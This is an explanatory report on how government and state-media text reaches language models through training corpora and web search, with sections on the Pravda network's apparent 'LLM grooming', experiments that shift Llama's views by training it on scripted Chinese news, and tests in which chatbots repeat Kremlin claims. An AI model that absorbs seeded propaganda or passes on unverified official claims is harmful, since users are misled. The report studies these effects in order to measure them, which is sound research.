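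Suppose that 2% of a corpus is government pages and 10% is news, that half the words in a news story relay what sources told the reporter, and that three-quarters of those words come from officials. Official speech in the news would then make up 3.75% of the corpus, almost twice the share of government pages. These inputs are invented except for the three-quarters, which is Sigal's figure for two elite newspapers more than half a century ago. Online news today also draws on social media, leaked footage and activists' counts, so the share from officials may be lower.

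In 1990, W. Lance Bennett proposed that mainstream journalists adjust the range of views in their coverage to match the range among officials, which he called "indexing". In his account, newspapers carry arguments on both sides of a war when the legislature is split over it, but critics outside government mostly disappear from the news when the main parties agree, however many critics there are. His evidence came from the New York Times's coverage of American policy towards Nicaragua in the 1980s, where the opinions in the paper largely followed the debate in Congress.

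If that pattern holds more widely, a model trained on American news would learn to treat the range of views among officials as the range of reasonable opinion. It could readily criticise a president, because the other party does so every day, but still tend not to question positions that both parties share. Testing only whether it will criticise named leaders would not reveal this.

Encyclopedias also give officials a lot of space. Gururangan and colleagues report that seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia are US presidents, and an eighth is Queen Victoria. A mention isn't an endorsement, and much of Wikipedia's coverage of presidents is unflattering.

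Quoting a figure also differs from asserting it. The sentence "the ministry said that 3,117 people died" is true whatever the real toll, and a careful reader treats the number as the ministry's claim. A model trained to predict text could learn the same distinction, especially where reporters put a rival figure next to the official one, as the Associated Press did with Iran's death toll. But the official number still appears beside the event thousands of times, and headlines often omit the attribution.

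### Does a large share produce deference?

Training on a lot of official text is less likely to make a model defer to officials than one might expect, because most of that text takes no position that anyone disputes. Patents describe inventions such as valves, and procurement notices are requests for bids on projects such as bridges. Some official text contains arguments against the government, since parliamentary records include the opposition's speeches and courts sometimes rule against ministers. The web outside official sites also contains an enormous amount of complaint about governments.

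The influence of official text on a model's answer should depend on its share of the passages that address the question. Suppose 43% of the pages in a corpus are official, but only ten of the 100 pages that discuss how many people died at a certain protest are. The government's version then has a 10% share of the relevant pages. In another corpus, only 1% of pages may be official, but a small agency may have written nine of the ten pages about its own budget. On this reasoning, deference that comes from the volume of text should be strongest on obscure subjects, about which few others have written, and weakest on famous controversies.

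But this can't explain everything, because no training text covered the invented agencies in *Whose Facts Win?*. The models that trusted them must have applied some general lesson about official bodies. They might have learned it from routine official text such as registries, statutes and forms. Other pages repeat what these documents state and seldom contradict it, so a model could come to expect claims with an official label to be correct. That expectation becomes deference when the model applies it to a ministry's account of its own conduct. If this is right, even patents and regulations could contribute a little, though no one has shown that they do.

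An experiment could settle much of this by training otherwise identical models on different amounts of ordinary government text and measuring how far each trusts official sources. Several teams have trained such models but haven't measured their trust in official sources. Kandpal and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora, including KL3M, which consists almost entirely of government documents. The KL3M model did worse than the Common Pile model on all seven tests of knowledge and common sense, but none of those tests involved conflicting sources. The models were also very weak, scoring 26% to 30% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, so testing them for deference might not reveal much.

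Two larger models from the same project would be better subjects. Both have 7 billion parameters and were trained on about a trillion tokens, but one was trained mostly on patents for the first third of its run. Over the whole run, patents made up about 24% of its training text, compared with 4% for the other model. The two had nearly the same average score on standard tests (53.5 and 53.8), so a difference in how they treat official sources would be hard to attribute to general ability. The patent-heavy model was also trained on more old books, which makes the comparison somewhat harder to interpret.

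Nguyen and colleagues trained one model on their full mixture and another without its web portion, which includes the government sites, but they too reported only ability scores. A more direct test would compare a model trained on the full mixture with one for which only the 11 billion tokens from government sites were replaced with other web text, giving both the paired tables from *Whose Facts Win?* It would also need questions about contested events, which those tables leave out.

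## How does state-controlled media reach language models, and how much of it is there?

Governments also reach language models through state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT and China's Xinhua news agency, where the government sets the editorial line. Some other state media, such as the BBC, decide for themselves what to report. Developers may collect state-controlled outlets' articles as training text, or an assistant may find them in a live web search, a step engineers call retrieval.

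State-controlled articles are easy to collect, largely because they are free. Many commercial newspapers need subscribers and put their articles behind paywalls, and the New York Times has sued to stop AI companies from using its work without payment. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that state-owned outlets have not faced the same financial pressure and often leave their articles open to everyone. They also publish a great deal, often in translation for readers abroad. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found 8.3 million pages from Russian state media and 160,000 from Ukrainian state media in the English web pages it examined. Other websites then copy these articles. In China, some newspapers have to print articles the government has written.

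### State media in web crawls

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* draws its outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets on their funding, ownership and editorial control. It extracts every page at the outlets' 1,183 web addresses from two corpora: FineWeb, which covers English pages crawled between 2013 and 2025, and FineWeb-2, which covers other languages up to 2024. This yielded 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

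The total falls to 58 million if each page is counted only once, because Common Crawl often revisits the same page. Nearly all the repeats are in English, where the count falls from 79 million articles to 21 million. FineWeb keeps repeats from different crawls because models trained that way performed better. Training a model on all of FineWeb would include the average English state media article almost four times.

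State media made up 0.36% of English web pages in 2013, about 0.6% in early 2017 and only 0.19% in 2025. From 2013 to 2025, the share of state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%.

Multiplying the two sets of figures suggests that the controlled share of state media rose to 93% mainly because independent state outlets almost disappeared from the category. Independent outlets fell from 0.22% of all English pages in 2013 to 0.01% in 2025. Controlled outlets supplied about 0.14% in 2013, 0.39% in early 2017 and 0.18% in 2025.

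The controlled share jumped in late 2016 because the number of controlled pages more than doubled. But its last jump, from about 70% at the end of 2023 to 93% in mid-2025, happened because the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages changed much less. The researchers infer from the page counts that publishers were asking web crawlers to stay away, which a site can do with a short text file.

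Publishers that block crawlers have good reason to, since they get nothing in return for their articles. Private newspapers are among them, so government-controlled outlets may now make up a much larger share of the news that crawlers can still collect. However, the study did not calculate state media's share of news pages.

The percentages also depend on the ratings. The researchers applied State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and funds Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia, from "independent" to "controlled". A Voice of America article from 2014 therefore counts as controlled. On these ratings, the American broadcasters are the largest controlled source in English, with about 9.2 million pages, ahead of Russia's outlets. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still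 rises, from 33% to 82%, but the trend is less extreme.

### Languages with little other text

In languages with less text on the web, a few state outlets can supply a large part of it. These are the figures for nine of the languages in FineWeb-2:

| Language | Pages in the corpus | From state media | Of those, rated controlled | Of those, rated independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 59% | 0% |
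| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 63% | 0% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 60% | 2% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85% | 15% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83% | 9% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91% | 2% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94% | 4% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 75% | 25% |

The last two columns don't always add up to 100% because some outlets have no rating. This matters most for the languages at the top. Only 59% of the Uyghur state media pages come from outlets rated as controlled, so those outlets supply about 10% of the Uyghur text rather than 17.8%. For Belarusian, they supply just under 5%.

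A "controlled" rating also doesn't show which government is in control. Radio Free Asia, which has published in Uyghur for many years and is highly critical of Beijing, counts as controlled under the 2025 ratings. So some of the controlled Uyghur text may oppose the Chinese government's position.

A high state share can also be harmless. Norwegian Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, has nearly the same share as Belarusian, but all of it comes from independent public broadcasting. In Uyghur, the 17.8% amounts to about 30,000 pages, which is very little text for a large model, but the model has few other Uyghur pages to learn from.

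The count also misses some state media. India's, for example, are mainly radio and television with little text online, so they barely appear in the data. The address list contains only outlets' current websites, so an outlet that has changed its address may be missing from earlier years.

### State text on other people's websites

Counting web addresses misses state text that others have republished. Waight and colleagues therefore searched for the wording of state-coordinated media, meaning text that a state has scripted or selected for publication.

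The researchers compared two collections of Chinese articles with 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus that, like FineWeb, derives from Common Crawl. One collection held about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

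The method breaks each text into overlapping runs of five words and measures how many runs two texts share. If no run occurs twice within a text, the score is:

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in the web page × runs in the article)

If a page and an article have 400 runs each and share 80, they score 80/400, or 0.2. The researchers counted any score of at least 0.2 as a match. A page with 1,600 runs would need to share 160 with the same article to match. A page can therefore match by copying a few paragraphs, and most matches are partial overlaps of this sort rather than reprints.

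Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among those that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one found signs of copying in 86% and the other in 95%. Most of the weakest matches are therefore not coincidences, though some probably are.

About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The same test using a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles matched 0.13%. Among pages that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, such as Mao Zedong or the National People's Congress, between 3.3% and 24% matched, whereas pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Official wording is thus most common in the text from which a model would learn about Chinese politics.

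Only 12.2% of the matching pages were on known government or news websites. Such sites supply 7.64% of all the Chinese pages, so a page on one of them is only about 1.7 times as likely to match as a page elsewhere. The ten sites with the most matches include Xinhua and the Beijing Communist Party committee's news site, but also the websites of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction.

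The researchers suggest two explanations. Common Crawl collects pages from newspapers that must print government scripts, and standard official phrases spread across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering it. They think the second is probably more common. If so, many of the 3.1 million pages contain official language but weren't written by the state.

### Why the two counts of Chinese text differ

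Counting web addresses puts state media at about 0.2% of the Chinese data, while matching text gives 1.64%, about eight times as much. Republication probably explains much of the gap. In the data from Waight and colleagues, only 12.2% of the matching pages are on known government and news sites, so a search of those sites alone would miss about seven in eight matches. The pages it would find make up 0.2% of all Chinese pages, about the same share as counting addresses gives.

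It is a coincidence that this calculation also gives 0.2%, because the two studies measured different things in different corpora. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* counted every page from a state media outlet, whatever its subject, including Chinese-language pages from other countries' broadcasters. It left out government websites. Addresses belonging to Chinese government bodies and courts supply 1.65% of the Chinese pages in CulturaX, so including them would have raised an address count considerably. (This is almost the same number as the 1.64% that matched, but most of the pages are different.)

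The 12.2% figure is probably too low, since the researchers' list of news sites is incomplete. The 1.64% may also be too low as a measure of government influence, because the two collections contain only some of the text that the Chinese state scripts or selects. The researchers found more matches when they instead used Xinhua articles and transcripts of the main state television news. Counting addresses therefore probably understates the amount of state text in Chinese several times over. The gap could be smaller in countries where the government has less power over what others publish.

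Republication can also hide a text's origin from a model. A government slogan on a machinery company's website has no official label. A model that learns a position from thousands of such pages may repeat it because it is common, without giving weight to the government's status. That would not be deference as defined here, although the user might get the same answer.

### What commercial models have memorised

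The training text of ChatGPT and Claude is secret, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of state-coordinated media in it by testing whether the models could complete phrases typical of that media. They picked the 1,000 sequences of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated text from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words of each sequence, and compared its continuation with the real one.

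They counted a phrase as memorised if the model's ending nearly matched the original. Their score was the number of single-character changes needed to turn one ending into the other, divided by the length of the longer ending. It had to be below 0.4, so a 20-character ending could contain up to seven differences.

The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed 3% to almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The state phrases were harder to predict by a standard measure of uncertainty, so the models were probably not just guessing easy endings.

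These percentages don't measure how much state text the models were trained on, because models memorise only a small part of their training text, mostly passages that occur many times, and the researchers deliberately chose common phrases. Some of the phrases are also slogans, such as a list of the Communist Party's guiding theories, which could have come from a school essay or a critical article. The researchers therefore repeated the test with longer phrases and with random three-sentence passages from scripted news, and again found memorised text. The models were very likely trained on some state-coordinated articles, but how many is unknown. Waight and colleagues separately tested whether such text changes a model's answers.

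### State media in live search

A model with no state media in its training text could still repeat a government's claims after finding them online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. The researchers asked four models from 2024 to choose which country each territory belongs to, using the languages of the countries that claim it. The models answered with no documents, with Wikipedia articles or with state media articles.

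In one version of the test, the model received articles only from the country whose language the question was in. A question in Russian came with Russian state media and a question in Ukrainian with Ukrainian state media. The researchers then compared how often the answers agreed with Wikipedia:

bias = (agreement in the controlling country's language − agreement in the other claimants' languages) / agreement in the other claimants' languages

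The controlling country is the one that holds the territory. If 80% of answers in its language agree with Wikipedia, but only 40% of answers in the other claimants' languages do, the bias is 100%. The bias exceeded 100% for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, when they were given the English-language articles that each country publishes for foreigners. Articles in the country's own language had a weaker effect. The English articles may make a stronger case for the government's position, or the models may be more easily influenced by English text. The experiment doesn't show which.

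Giving the model articles from all the claimants made its answers more consistent across languages, but its English answers then agreed with Wikipedia least. Overall, state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons, raised it in 2 and made little difference in 6. Wikipedia articles raised agreement in 7 of 8 comparisons, as expected, since the correct answers also came from Wikipedia. The models tested are now old, and a real search would rarely return only one government's outlets.

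Two tests from 2026 used newer assistants and real web searches, and their headline results seem to conflict. The unfavourable result comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation. GDI asked about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage, a situation known as a data void. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

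One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. GDI says it had not. Mistral Large once answered yes and gave Russia's defence ministry as its source, without any caveat. This looks like deference, though the model may have found no other source. GDI asked the question eight times, and Mistral's answers ranged from this unqualified yes to saying there was no evidence for the claim. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation.

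NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a better result. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, to test six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or by groups aligned with them. Each chatbot was asked two questions in English about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

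### Why the tests disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard had already published or prepared fact-checks of its 15 stories, and the stories concerned events that other outlets were likely to cover, so a chatbot that searched the web could often find a correction. GDI picked claims for which a search would find little except the Russian version. NPR also cites work by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give less accurate answers when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

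The two tests also score answers differently. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeat a claim and then cast doubt on it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, which is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's. In NPR's test, about a quarter of answers failed to debunk the story, including muddled answers that were partly right. The GDI and NPR figures aren't directly comparable, but 20% and 34% are much closer to NPR's 25% than 70% is.

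NPR's test covered six chatbots, not including Mistral, and the AI summaries that appear above search results. The summaries did worse than the chatbots overall, though Google's debunked most of the false stories while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. The chatbots offered something that challenged the false story more often than ordinary search results did, but they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them.

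Web search can expose chatbots to false reports about breaking news before corrections appear. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard found that search improved some chatbots' answers but also made them more likely to repeat falsehoods about breaking news. Publishers that block AI companies' search crawlers could make this worse, because chatbots can't read their corrections.

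Blocking the state outlets may not help much. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers drawing on those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to 1. But the number agreeing with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13), and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. The claims may have been available on other sites, much as Chinese official text is.

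### The Pravda network

Most state media are written for people, but the Russian Pravda network may be aimed at language models. Its sites, about 150 of them, republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites seem to have very few readers. The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

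The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suspects that the network's intended audience is AI, and calls the practice "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group's account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes this only as a "potential intent". The network could also be publishing huge numbers of articles to influence search engines or to impress whoever pays for it.

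Estimates of the network's success vary widely. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower rate. The researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims, running the tests in Manchester and Bern. According to a University of Technology Sydney summary (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues think such references can result from data voids rather than manipulation. Their study was small, and its results, like NewsGuard's, depend heavily on which claims the researchers chose.

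Deliberate seeding can also fill a data void. A network that publishes thousands of articles about an obscure village may be the only source on it, so it doesn't need to outnumber other sources.

Most of the evidence that the network works concerns search. Chatbots have cited its pages, which shows that they can find them. NewsGuard's 15 stories dated from April 2022 to February 2025, and the newest were almost certainly too recent to be in the training text of chatbots in use in March 2025. A model could have learned the older stories from the network's pages in training, but it could equally have found them online or learned them from the state media that the network copies. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots, but NewsGuard's results don't establish this.

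Seeding through training is plausible. All the Russian state media pages in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 total about 14.5 million over more than a decade. The network's output for 2024 alone would equal a quarter of that if a developer collected all of it, though developers would probably discard much of it when they remove duplicates and low-quality pages. There is also some evidence that recent articles can affect models through training. NPR reports that Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. False articles might influence answers in the same way.

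A better test would be to switch off web search and compare models trained before and after the network began publishing. Researchers could also use the phrase-completion method of Waight and colleagues. They would need phrases found only on the network's own sites, such as distinctive translation errors, because a model that completed a sentence the network had copied from a Russian news agency might have learned it from the agency.

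## Does training on state media change what models say about governments?

A corpus can contain a lot of state text without much effect on the model, because the model is also trained on so much other text. Waight and colleagues therefore trained a model on extra state-written news and compared its answers before and after. They then looked for the same pattern in commercial models, whose training they could not control, by asking them about China and later about 37 other countries.

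### Adding scripted news to a model

The researchers started from Llama 2 13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. Its training data contained very little Chinese text, and so almost no Chinese state media. They made three copies and continued pretraining each on different Chinese text. For the first, they used newspaper articles that follow a script from the central government. For the second, they used unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. For the third, they used ordinary web pages from CulturaX, after removing any that resembled state-coordinated text.

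Each copy read 64,000 passages of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400. They then trained every version on the same 6,706 example questions and answers, mostly in English, so that it could respond to users. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each version's answers with those of a Llama 2 that had received the examples but no extra Chinese text. The score is a win rate:

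win rate = questions where the retrained model's answer is more favourable to China / all questions

After further training on 6,400 scripted passages, Llama 2 had a win rate of almost 80% on 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference. With so few questions, chance could move that figure by six or seven points either way, but it would still be far above 50%. The passages contain at most 3.3 million tokens, while Llama 2's original training used about two trillion.

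All three kinds of Chinese text raised the win rate above 50%, meaning that each made the model more favourable to Beijing. Scripted news raised it most. The gap between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative result, because both come from state-controlled newspapers and cover similar subjects. However, the articles were matched only by broad topics such as "local politics", so they may still differ in what they report as well as how they report it.

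A win rate counts how often one answer is more favourable, not by how much. When GPT-4o instead rated each answer on its own, scripted news again produced the largest increase in positive answers. Two of the questions give a sense of the size of the change (the answers are paraphrased):

| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent, since they follow the law and someone monitors the results |
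| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party | Yes, and China has a multi-party system |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system | Yes, but candidates need government approval and many rules are unfair |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that reflects "people's democracy" | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct severely |

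The answers on autocracy correspond closely to the amount of state control over the training text, but the answers on elections don't. The original model's answer on elections was already fairly positive, and the most critical answer came from the model trained on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, which can still print unflattering facts.

The effect was strongest in Chinese and next strongest in Japanese. It was smaller in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese than Japanese does. Answers in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese changed less, and English answers about China also became somewhat more favourable. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China.

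Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model, and reached the same conclusions. In another variation, they translated the example questions and answers into Chinese, and the effect of the scripted news shrank, so later training in a language can apparently undo some of what a model learned from that language's news.

Another experiment supports the general point that changing a model's training text changes its politics. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B on matched political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. In simulated debates, the original model and the Wikipedia copy were more receptive to left-wing users. The Grokipedia copy was more receptive to right-wing users, especially the radical right.

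In both experiments, the new text came last in training, and later text probably has more influence than earlier text. The extra training also used only one kind of text, whereas a commercial model is trained on state media mixed in with everything else. The Llama result therefore shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but not how far it has shifted ChatGPT's or Claude's.

The retrained Llama's answers do not quite show deference, since the model may only have repeated what was common in its training text. Testing the retrained copies on the paired tables from *Whose Facts Win?* would show whether training on scripted news also raises a model's trust in government sources.

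### The same question in Chinese and English

If text in a language mainly affects answers in that language, a commercial model trained on Chinese state media should give answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues preregistered a test of this prediction. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, such as whether Xi Jinping is a good leader or whether the National People's Congress is a rubber stamp.

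Nine research assistants then compared the answers. To hide which language each answer came from, the researchers translated them so that both answers in a pair appeared in the same language. On 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on average. On 191 questions about other countries and their leaders, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

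The 52.8% is an average over some questions where most assistants found the Chinese answer more favourable and others where most found the English one more favourable. A larger test, which put 828 questions about six countries to four models and used GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges, suggests a reason. Answers to Chinese prompts were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, with rates between 53.5% and 77.8%, but there was no clear preference for the US or Britain. This is roughly what one would expect if Chinese state media articles influence the models, since those media help to justify other authoritarian governments. It would also fit a general sympathy for those countries among Chinese writers.

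For questions about China, the Chinese-language answer was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Within each company, the larger model had the higher percentage. These are only two comparisons, but they give no reason to think the problem disappears as models grow.

Questions designed by researchers may not resemble what people ask, so the team took 822 real prompts about Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

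In a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, 46 began with a request to write something, such as a school essay, and only 29 with a request for information or an opinion. A slanted essay could reach more readers than a slanted answer, though the study did not look at essays separately.

### Thirty-seven other countries

China controls its press unusually tightly, so the team next tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere. They picked 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Most of the Turkmen text online about Turkmenistan's politics presumably comes from Turkmenistan, whereas a dozen or more governments influence what appears in Arabic. The team asked 4,941 questions, about 134 per country, each in both English and the national language.

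For countries with the least press freedom, models' answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than their answers in English. For countries with the most press freedom, the two were about equal, or the national-language answers were slightly more critical. The pattern held when the researchers used other measures of censorship and media control instead of their press freedom index. It also mostly held when they compared each language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English, except for Claude Sonnet when the comparison language was Chinese.

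For a claim about press freedom, the sample is effectively 37 countries rather than 4,941 questions. Press freedom is also correlated with other differences between countries. The six freest countries in the sample are all Nordic or Baltic, and the ten least free are all in Asia, if Turkey counts. These groups differ in wealth, in how much online text exists in their languages, and perhaps in how people write about authority.

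To address part of this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. If Turkmen or Vietnamese text were just more polite, answers about the US should also have been warmer in those languages, but they generally weren't. Answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of less free countries.

The pattern was weaker for questions about named leaders than for questions about countries and institutions, especially in the Claude models. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency to avoid judging politicians. If they are right, avoiding a judgment can hide a bias that the training text produced.

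### Results for newer models

The main results concern models that their makers have since retired. The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, according to *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the research team in Good Authority. The team has since rerun the two-language and 37-country comparisons on newer models, but not the training experiment.

*Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The cross-country pattern also persisted in current models, for which the team reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

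The reruns also drop every question that a model refused to answer in either language. In the original method, when a model refused in one language, the judge usually found the other answer more favourable, so a refusal in English could make the Chinese answer seem favourable. Dropping these questions makes the measure fairer but discards a lot of data for some models. In *Cross-National Audit*, the page on the 37 countries, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%.

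Comparing a model's answers between languages can also miss favourable treatment that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time, a small gap, because the English answers were already full of official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* therefore uses the Bradley-Terry rule to place every model's answers in both languages on a single scale. On that scale, V4 Pro is the most pro-China model in either language, with about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer. A company could also close the gap between languages by translating every question into English before the model answers it, but this would not remove any influence state media had on the English answers.

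### Other explanations

Chinese text may favour China even where officials didn't influence it, because people often write warmly about their own country. The training experiment partly supports this, since ordinary web pages also made Llama more favourable. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar topics, which general warmth towards China can't easily explain.

For commercial models, the influence of state media is harder to separate from that of ordinary writers. The questions about Britain and the US show that the models don't praise every country in Chinese, but they might still praise China because ordinary Chinese writers do. The 37-country comparison helps. People in free countries presumably write warmly about home too, but answers in the national language are more favourable mainly where the press is not free. The comparison doesn't rule out that ordinary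 people in less free countries write more positively about their governments, out of conviction or caution.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, offers independent evidence that fits either explanation. He asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 112 languages, how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war. The models favoured Ukraine even in Russian, but less strongly than in Ukrainian. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to +100 (fully pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin.

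Across 35 countries with survey data, the scores correlated at 0.57 with the share of people who view Russia favourably. State media could have shaped both the opinions and the training text, or the models could simply have learned public opinion from that text. Chupilkin did not trace any answer to a training document. Sango, the main language of the Central African Republic, had the score closest to zero (−27), but models are trained on little Sango text and may interpret the statements less accurately.

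Most of these results rely on one language model to rate the answers of another. The human test of GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same figure as the automated one (75.3% and 72.6%), though with a different set of questions. The researchers also used a sample of human ratings to correct the automated results for the two-language comparison, and the estimates hardly changed. GPT-4o and Claude Opus rated Claude's answers similarly, and most of the reruns used a panel of six judges. The Llama experiment used only GPT-4o as the judge, but a constant bias in its ratings would affect all three kinds of training text equally.

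Translating the answers hid their original language but might also have changed their tone. If translation from Chinese made answers sound warmer, answers about Britain and the US should have sounded warmer too, and they didn't. Translating the questions is a harder problem, because "democracy" in Chinese political writing often includes the party's own notion of people's democracy. The question of whether China is democratic may therefore mean something slightly different in Chinese. But if a model has learned the official sense of the word from official text, that is a form of the influence under study.

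A model asked a question in Chinese might infer that the reader is Chinese and sycophantically give an answer that such a reader would like. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested a related idea by telling models the user's nationality before asking about international conflicts. Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, showed a statistically significant net shift towards the user's country, with 21% of its answers moving that way and 9% moving the other way. This result weakens the sycophancy explanation but doesn't rule it out, because models may react more to the language of a question than to a stated nationality. The Llama experiment also weakens it, because all the copies had the same training in how to answer users and differed only in the other text they were trained on.

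The experiment used Llama 2 13B, which is far smaller than the leading commercial models. To save computing power, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The result held with a different model and with even fewer adjustable parameters. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the experiment on a model such as GPT-5.5, and training large models from scratch with and without state media would be extremely expensive.

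### A conflicting result

Bladon and Bent (2026) argue in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that geopolitical bias comes from post-training. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions, using short stories about conflicts between two countries. In one story, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The model had to pick the country that acted more justifiably. The score is the log odds that it favoured China, so zero is neutral.

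The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 when asked in English, which is close to neutral. The finished version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. If Chinese training text alone made models favour China, the base version should have favoured it too. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral, although Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their test may miss preferences that a base model doesn't express in a forced choice.

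Their data also give some support to an effect of training text. All seven base models became more favourable to China when the prompt was in Chinese. The average increase was 0.32, which raises the odds by nearly 40%. The rise in the odds is about 20% without the two least reliable base models, Mistral's, which rarely gave a usable answer, and GLM's, which may have had some post-training. The effect is small compared with the change in Qwen's finished version. Among the finished models, five of the seven became more favourable to China in Chinese and two became less favourable, which could easily be chance.

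Other tests also disagree about whether the language of a prompt affects a model's answers. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences when it translated its prompts into Russian, French and Chinese. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found 30 cases in which changing the language altered a model's stance.

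The two main studies may disagree partly because they asked different kinds of questions. Waight and colleagues mostly asked for open-ended judgements of governments and leaders, which state media constantly write about in set phrases. A base model has no such phrases to copy when it is asked about an imaginary aircraft. The two studies' findings are compatible if training on state media shapes how a model describes the Chinese government, while post-training has more influence on which country it favours in a new dispute.

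### When the influence should be strongest

Waight and colleagues hypothesise that an institution has the most influence on a model under three conditions. The evidence for each is uneven.

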